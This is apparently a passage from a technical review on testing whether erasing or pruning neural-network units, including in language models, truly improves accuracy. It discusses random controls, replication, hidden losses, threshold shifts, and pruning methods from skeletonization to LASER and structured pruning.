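A confirmed gain could still come from disturbing the network in general, so the next comparison is with random sets that have the same number of units in each layer as the selected set. The layer counts should match because some layers are much more sensitive to damage than others. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) used this kind of control. Erasing 20 selected units in every layer reduced performance by an average of 23.5%, while erasing 20 random units per layer did almost no harm.

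In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) show how much a conclusion can depend on the control. They trained small models on English and one of 15 other languages, usually introducing English later. They tested the models' English grammar with pairs of sentences, counting a model as right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each grammatical pattern, they selected the 5% of units that responded most reliably to the grammatical sentences. They set these units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units drawn with five different seeds.

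Erasing selected units inside the attention and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. The researchers also erased parts of the *hidden states*, the running total of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Erasing selected parts lowered accuracy, but erasing random parts lowered it by about as much. Without the random control, the drop from erasing the selected parts would have looked like evidence that they handled grammar.

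When the researchers put a translation of the grammatical sentence in front of each pair, erasing the selected hidden states lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. Random erasures also became more harmful, but the damage from the two no longer matched. Issam and colleagues suggest that the translation moves grammatical processing into the last layers, where little of the network is left to repair the damage. Because the effect of random erasures can differ between conditions, each condition needs its own random control.

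When the translation was present, erasing random attention units slightly raised accuracy in some models. Issam and colleagues take this as a sign of how specialised the selected units were. It also means that a small gain alone doesn't show that the erased units were harmful.

A retest of "hallucination neurons" raises the same concern. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that under 0.1% of a language model's MLP units could predict when it would give a false answer, and that scaling their activations changed how often it gave one. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for such units in two models with 4 billion parameters and set them to zero.

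| Accuracy | Intact | Selected units erased | Random units from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, general trivia (9 units) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical questions (7 units) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Erasing the units associated with false answers made both models less accurate. Cavus and colleagues describe the effects as much smaller than those in the original study, perhaps because they erased so few units and labelled answers more strictly. They conclude that the effects are still significant and that erasing random units does not reproduce them, but their table supports this less strongly. On trivia, erasing the selected units lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and erasing random units lowered it by 1.4. On biomedical questions, erasing random units raised accuracy by twice as much as erasing the selected ones lowered it. The p-values, below 0.001 and 0.026,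 come from comparing the selected erasure with the intact model. The more important comparison is between the selected and random erasures, which a paired test could have made.

The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. If none of *B* random sets does as well as the selected one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.17 for five sets and just below 0.05 for 20. It also helps to include a stricter control, made of units whose erasure changes about as many answers as erasing the selected ones.

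### Other training runs and prompt wordings

A gain may depend on accidents in one training run, so the experimenter has to retrain the network from several random starts and repeat the whole procedure each time. This includes the search for units to erase, because unit 12 in one network has no particular connection to unit 12 in another. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) did this for a harmful erasure. In each of ten retrained networks, erasing the most influential unit made the network end words too early, although the position of that unit varied.

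Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, but the experiment can be repeated on other models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) erased units associated with the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. Performance fell by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. Erasing random units had almost no effect in either model, so the control was sound. Even so, a conclusion drawn from GPT-2 Small would not have held for GPT-2 Medium.

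The choice of units can also vary when the model stays the same. Cavus and colleagues repeated their selection on five random resamples of the training examples. On average, two selections shared about 60% to 80% of their units, depending on the dataset. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected units correlated strongly with a unit that the method had not selected, so the method may have picked somewhat arbitrarily from groups of similar units. A gain can still be real in this case, but it is hard to show that one particular unit was hurting performance.

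Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether hallucination neurons work across subjects such as law, finance and computer code. They measured how often a detector based on these neurons ranked a false answer above a true one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.783 within the same subject but 0.563 on a different one. Although the study tested prediction rather than erasure, its result is a good reason to test a gain on subjects other than the one used to find the units.

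The experimenter should also rephrase the instructions, reorder the options and change the answer labels, then run the intact and erased models on each version. If a gain appears with only one wording, the erasure may have corrected a misreading of that prompt. Large harmful effects can be very stable, but small gains have not yet been shown to be. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified the same three critical units under 16 different input conditions, and erasing them also severely damaged other versions of the model.

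### Hidden losses on other tasks and classes

Li, Pang and colleagues found that the same adjustment could help on commonsense questions and hurt on sentiment, so a confirmed gain on one task may come with losses on others. The experimenter should count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong, separately for each class and for a range of other tasks, including ordinary text prediction for a language model.

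Checking many tasks for losses is another search, so a loss can turn up by chance. Kübler and colleagues suggest three tests for this. The pooled test adds up the fixes and breaks over all tasks and is best at finding a small loss that affects most of them. The "max drop" test finds the task with the most lopsided changes for its size, then simulates coin tosses for every task to see how often chance would produce a result at least as lopsided in at least one of them. Fisher's method combines each task's p-value into one and is a compromise between the other two.

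For example, suppose an erasure changes 60 outcomes on each of ten tasks, and on the worst task it breaks 42 correct answers and fixes 18 errors. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the chance of at least 42 breaks would be 0.13% on a single task and about 1.3% on at least one of the ten. The loss on the worst task is therefore probably real, but a test that pools all ten tasks could miss it if breaks and fixes were balanced on the other nine.

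An erasure may reduce accuracy even when the measured loss is not statistically significant. If 60 of a task's 1,000 examples switch between correct and incorrect, the standard deviation of the accuracy difference is about 0.8 points, so a true loss of 1 point could easily go unnoticed. A range of plausible losses is therefore more informative than a report of no significant loss.

### Another replacement value and a shifted threshold

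The gain should also appear when the unit is set to another value, such as its average, instead of zero. Li and Subramani found that these two replacements gave broadly similar results, but some results differed more, including those for addition in three of their five models. A gain that appears only with zero may come from the constant shift that zeroing causes, which changing the biases could produce instead.

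With two possible answers, changing the output biases is equivalent to moving the threshold at which the network switches from one answer to the other. If an erasure only corrects the network's tendency to give one answer too often, moving the threshold can correct it too.

In the example below, the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, and the intact model answers "yes" too often. The last row assumes that the model's scores for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width.

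| | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Unit erased | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| Threshold shifted, nothing erased | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The erasure raises accuracy by 3 points, but so does moving the threshold. The erased model is no better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should set the threshold on the selection split, then use McNemar's test on the confirmation split to compare the erased model with the original model at the new threshold.

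*RBCorr* (2026) applies a similar correction to language models that favour certain answer options, using 100 examples to estimate the bias. The gains on individual datasets were mostly small, with the largest on a task with three options. A larger gain from an erasure could therefore have another cause, but confirming this requires trying the correction on the same model and task. *Benford's Curse* (2025) describes an erasure that needs this comparison. To correct a bias towards the digit 1, it erases the 0.01% of units that most favour that digit, only while the model is writing a digit. A simpler way to attempt the same correction would be to lower the score for "1" by a fixed amount whenever the model is writing a digit.

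*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) studied networks that label attributes of faces and had become more biased after pruning. Setting a new threshold for each attribute almost eliminated the bias effects, even in networks that had lost up to 90% of their weights. If a new threshold also matches the gain from erasing a unit, it is the better choice, because it leaves the unit available for inputs where it is needed.

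## Removing units permanently, with and without retraining

Pruning a unit permanently deletes it, along with its incoming and outgoing weights. If a unit receives 1,000 inputs and feeds 1,000 units in the next layer, deleting it removes 2,000 weights, which makes the network smaller and faster. Researchers call the removal of whole units, feature maps or layers *structured pruning*. *Unstructured pruning* sets individual weights to zero and usually leaves the units in place, so its results are only indirect evidence about deleting units.

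### Scores that go out of date

Suppose two hidden units both have an activation of 1 on every input, and each feeds the output through a weight of 1. The correct output is 2, and the error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs. Deleting either unit alone lowers the output to 1 and raises the error from 0 to 0.5. Deleting both lowers the output to 0 and raises the error to 2, which is more than the 1 obtained by adding the two separate increases. Once one unit is gone, deleting the other raises the error by 1.5 instead of 0.5.

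Retraining changes the scores again. With one unit left, training can raise its weight to 2, which brings the error back to 0. Deleting the remaining unit would now raise the error by 2, four times its original score. The retrained network is as accurate as the original, even though the deleted unit used to supply half of the output. Accuracy after retraining therefore measures how well the remaining units can be trained to replace a deleted unit, rather than what that unit contributed.

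For this reason, people usually delete a few units, rescore the rest and repeat. With direct erasure, deleting 1,000 of 10,000 units one at a time takes about 9.5 million runs over the data, while deleting them in ten batches of 100 takes about 95,500. The gradient estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass over the data for each round.

Vadera and Ameen (2021), in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, describe a 2015 study in which Han and colleagues repeatedly deleted a network's smallest weights and retrained it. Han's group cut the number of weights in two large image networks by factors of 9 and 12 without losing accuracy. Deleting weights in steps worked better than deleting the same share at once. An early deletion can still be a mistake, because a weight may become important after others are removed. In 2016, Guo and colleagues addressed this by allowing deleted weights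 to return, and reduced one of the same networks by a factor of more than 17.

### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky used a cycle of training, scoring and deleting in the late 1980s. They imagined a gate α on each unit, which multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence. The relevance of unit *i* is

ρ_i = E(α_i = 0) − E(α_i = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α_i, with the slope taken at α_i = 1

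where E is the error on the training data. The approximation is the same first-order estimate that later researchers applied to language models. The slope fluctuated during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average that gave 80% of the weight to earlier values.

The networks were trained with squared error, but relevance was computed from the absolute error, |target − output|. The slope of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches the target, which makes units that handle well-learned examples look unimportant. In one test, the output had to be on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. Networks with two hidden units used one for the rule about A and B and the other for the all-off case, which is only one of the 16 possible inputs. Average relevances for these two units were 1.49 and 0.17 with the absolute error, but 0.029 and 0.033 with the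 squared error, which wrongly ranks the unit for the all-off case first.

At an exact minimum of the squared error, that measure would fail completely, because every unit's first-order score would be zero.

The full procedure trains the network until all its outputs are close enough to their targets, deletes the unit with the lowest relevance and retrains. The experimenter decides in advance how many units to delete. Mozer and Smolensky compared networks trimmed this way with networks that started with the final number of hidden units. One task was a four-bit multiplexer, in which two control inputs determine which of four data inputs the output should copy. The other was to learn 20 random input-output pairs. A run failed if the network had not learned the task after 1,000 passes through the training data.

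| Task | Hidden units | Failures at final size from the start | Failures when trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 4, or 8 trimmed to 4 | 17% | 0% |
| Random pairs | 2, or 6 trimmed to 2 | 17% | 8.3% |

On the multiplexer, the trimmed networks also trained slightly faster, taking a median of 45 passes, including retraining, compared with 52 for the others. The result for random pairs is an average over ten sets of pairs. The trimmed networks failed more often than the others on one set (55% compared with 38%), but less often on the other nine (about 3% compared with 15%).

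These results concern only how well the networks learned their training examples. Mozer and Smolensky also hoped that trimming would improve accuracy on new data, but random pairs can't test this because they contain no pattern to apply to new inputs. The experiments do show that training a larger network and trimming it can be easier than training a small one from the start. Deleting a hidden unit often left performance acceptable even before retraining. This surprised Mozer and Smolensky, who had expected the networks to use all their units.

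### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, assumed that training had reached a minimum, where first-order scores are zero, and used the second-order term instead. They scored individual weights:

s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2

Here u_k is the weight and h_kk is the second derivative of the training error with respect to it. A large weight can have a low score if the error hardly curves in its direction. The formula also assumes that the error is close to quadratic and that the effects of separate deletions add up. The pair of identical units above breaks the last assumption, because each outgoing weight has a score of 0.5 but deleting both raises the error by 2.

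Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the true error rose faster than predicted. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in error on the training or test images. Deleting weights in order of their scores did less damage than deleting the smallest weights first.

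Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also used the second derivatives for pairs of weights, so their method accounts for how deletions interact. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

In a larger digit network, Le Cun and colleagues found that they could remove the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of weights. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on the test images, yet the network misclassified fewer test images. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task. They did not report how much accuracy improved, so the difference could have been only a few images.

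### Recovery after heavy damage

Meyes and colleagues tested whether retraining could restore accuracy after they erased filters from VGG-19, the image network in which they had also looked for gains from erasure. They took the two convolutional layers where erasures did the most harm, erased 25% of the filters in one of them, and retrained the network with the earlier layers frozen. After one pass through the training data, top-5 accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original. In one of the layers, the initial drop in accuracy varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters they erased, but this made little difference to the recovery.

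They then alternated between erasing and retraining on a single network. Each time, they chose a random 25% of the layer's filters, which could include some already erased, and they continued until about 80% were gone. Accuracy still returned to within 4 points of the original but never exceeded it, although they stopped some of the training early to save computation while accuracy was still rising.

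As with the word-vector dimensions in the tagging networks, recovery after retraining doesn't mean that the network had not been using what it lost.

The weights that survive pruning may not matter much if the network is then retrained. According to Vadera and Ameen, Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that when pruning removes whole channels (feature maps), training the smaller network from random weights works as well as keeping the surviving weights and retraining, or better. In that case, pruning contributes only the shape of the smaller network.

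O'Neill (2020), in *An Survey of Neural Network Compression*, cites studies from 1997 and 2017 that seem to conflict with this, because their pruned networks were more accurate than equally small networks trained from scratch. The results may differ because the researchers removed different things. The 2017 study compared large networks missing most of their individual weights with small networks that had all their weights, so the two had different shapes. When Liu and colleagues removed individual weights from networks trained on ImageNet, they also found that the surviving weights were worth keeping. Their result on channels is more relevant to removing whole units.

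### Why pruned networks sometimes generalise better

Pruned networks are sometimes more accurate on new data than the original networks. The oldest explanation is that a network with fewer weights is less able to fit noise in its training data. But Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that adding weights to large modern networks often improves accuracy on new data, which would suggest that removing weights should reduce it.

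Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, proposed that pruning helps because it disturbs the network during training, much as dropout does. They removed filters from image networks at set points while training them on CIFAR-10, and measured the immediate damage each time:

instability = (accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal) / accuracy before removal

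Stability is 1 minus this value. Its correlation with final test accuracy was −0.73 for the VGG11 network and −0.43 for ResNet18, so networks that the removals damaged more tended to end up more accurate. Removing the largest filters did more immediate damage than removing the smallest but led to higher final accuracy.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning helps by removing harmful units. If it did, the best filters to prune would be those whose removal immediately reduced accuracy the least, or even raised it.

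In a more direct test, Bartoldson and colleagues set the filters to zero for only 50 batches of 128 images, about an eighth of a pass through the training data, then let them resume training. The final accuracy nearly matched that of networks that had lost the filters permanently. Zeroing them for a single batch was not enough. Adding random noise to the weights also raised accuracy if it continued long enough. So in these networks, the gain did not require permanently reducing the number of weights.

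The benefit of disturbance had limits. When the researchers removed 59% of the weights in ResNet18 instead of 46%, removing the largest filters no longer worked better than removing the smallest. Most of the experiments also left out weight decay and altered copies of the training images, two common protections against overfitting, so noise could help more. With those protections, less stable pruning was still associated with higher accuracy.

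Jin and colleagues examined another possible cause, the extra training that comes with pruning in rounds. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to an earlier value and retrained the network. A network with 17% of its weights left has been through eight such rounds. To separate the effects of extra training and smaller size, they trained intact networks for the same time and on the same schedule, and narrower networks for the normal time.

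| Compared with the best pruned network | Original labels | Some labels replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, no weights removed | As accurate or more so | Less accurate on 9 of 13 benchmarks |
| Narrower network, normal training | Less accurate on 4 of 5 benchmarks | At most 2.1 points less accurate |

With the original labels, extra training is enough to explain the accuracy gain seen after pruning. VGG-16 networks given the extra training but not pruned were as accurate on CIFAR-10 as pruned networks that kept more than 1% of their weights.

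The result is different when some training labels are wrong. Jin and colleagues found that when 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the best pruned VGG-16 was 34.6 points more accurate on test images than the original. The original fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the correct ones. Its losses on the two differed by 0.03 to 0.13, depending on how many labels were wrong, while those of the pruned networks differed by 1.38 to 2.97. Narrower networks showed a similar effect, so the smaller number of weights does seem to matter here. Jin and colleagues removed individual weights, but the results for narrower networks suggest that having fewer units would also help.

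The two studies are compatible. Bartoldson and colleagues removed filters within a single training run, so extra rounds of training can't explain the differences they found between pruning methods. Their test of temporary zeroing used the normal CIFAR-10 labels, so it doesn't show whether disturbance alone would protect a network against wrong labels.

If a network performs better after pruning and retraining, the intact network should therefore be given the same extra training for comparison. Without that comparison, the gain is not evidence that the removed units were hurting performance.

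### Rank reduction in language models

If nobody retrains the network, extra training can't explain a gain. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found such gains in language models by removing parts of a single weight matrix. Their method, called LASER, relies on the *singular value decomposition*, which splits the effect of any matrix W on an input *x* into separate terms:

Wx = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · x) u_i

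Each term measures how far the input points in the direction v_i, multiplies the result by a strength σ_i, and adds that amount in the direction u_i. The term works like a hidden unit with activation v_i · x and no function *f*, so dropping it is the same as setting that unit to zero. However, each direction usually mixes many of the network's actual units. LASER keeps the strongest terms and drops the rest, which reduces the *rank* of the matrix.

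Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix, layer and number of terms on 20% of each dataset and measured the results on the other 80%. The table shows six of their eight tasks for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion).

| Task | GPT-J accuracy (%) | GPT-J loss | Llama 2 accuracy (%) | Llama 2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (CounterFact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 3.61 → 3.49 |
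| Harder open questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 3.15 → 2.97 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1.24 → 1.27 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 1.02 → 0.91 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 3.48 → 2.93 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 0.95 → 1.04 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 37.1 → 38.3 | 0.74 → 0.62 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 0.78 → 0.73 |

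Across eight tasks and three models (the third was RoBERTa), accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in the other. Because the test data were separate, luck in the search probably doesn't explain the larger gains. But each reduction was chosen for a particular model and task, so the results don't show that any single reduced model improved on every task.

In six of the 22 cases where accuracy rose, the loss rose too. One of the six is the largest gain, GPT-J's 26.6 points on predicting gender. Shifting the threshold between the two answers might achieve much of that gain.

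Sharma and colleagues also measured how well the reduced GPT-J predicted its training text. Reducing the matrices that feed the hidden units of the MLP blocks raised *perplexity* from 4.8 to 5.0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the mean loss per token, so the loss rose by about 0.04. The model became better at answering questions about facts but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, the task it was trained on. This is more consistent with a mismatch between training and test than with unfinished training.

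The gains on CounterFact came mostly from facts that are rare in the training text. Where the reduction corrected an answer, the intact model had often given a common word such as "the" or "of". The weaker terms alone produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the terms hold conflicting answers, and that combining them produces a common word instead of any of those answers.

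This is plausible, but "the" can also be a reasonable next word in a sentence that goes on to give the right answer. The test counted only the first token, so some of the gain may come from making the model answer immediately. But the model's answers also became more consistent. Of the questions it already got right, the share it also got right in every rewording rose by about 25 points.

### Structured pruning of language models

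Newer studies remove larger parts of language models to save computation, and what the models lose depends heavily on the task. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) examined models trained to reason step by step. When the researchers used general web text to decide what to remove, removing 30% of the model reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to below 10%. When they removed 20%, using a small set of GSM8K training problems preserved accuracy much better than using web text.

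At higher levels of pruning, methods that try to keep each layer's activations close to their original values no longer gained much from the task's own examples, while a method based on gradients still used them to recover a good part of the lost accuracy. This is probably because gradients measure the effect on the answer, whereas a layer's activations can change only a little overall and still lose something the answer depends on.

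Retraining doesn't always repair the damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed whole layers and retrained the models in several ways. The models recovered their ability to classify text more readily than their ability to write out a chain of reasoning. The researchers traced part of the remaining gap to lasting losses in arithmetic and in keeping track of brackets. Classification tests alone would have missed much of this damage. The researchers say longer training in several stages might restore these abilities but would require far more computation than they used.

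In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) asked whether a pruned model loses the ability to solve a problem or only becomes less likely to solve it on a given attempt. They removed hidden units, whole layers, or *experts*, which are blocks of units that a model uses for only some tokens. They then gave the original and pruned models the same number of attempts at mathematics and coding problems. Some heavily pruned models were less accurate than the original on a single attempt but solved as many problems, or more, when given many attempts.

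For example, suppose the original model has a 90% chance of solving half of the problems on each attempt and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 45% on one attempt and 50% over 32 attempts. If a pruned model has a 30% chance on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, its accuracy is 18% on one attempt but almost 60% over 32.

Song and Zheng also report that pruned models solved problems that the original had failed on all 32 attempts. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems, because if the original has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 32 about 72% of the time. The original would therefore also solve some new problems if it were given another 32 attempts, and the pruned model would have to solve more than that to show a gain. Severely pruned models also repeated themselves more and became less reliable, so a user would need more attempts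 and a way to recognise the correct one.
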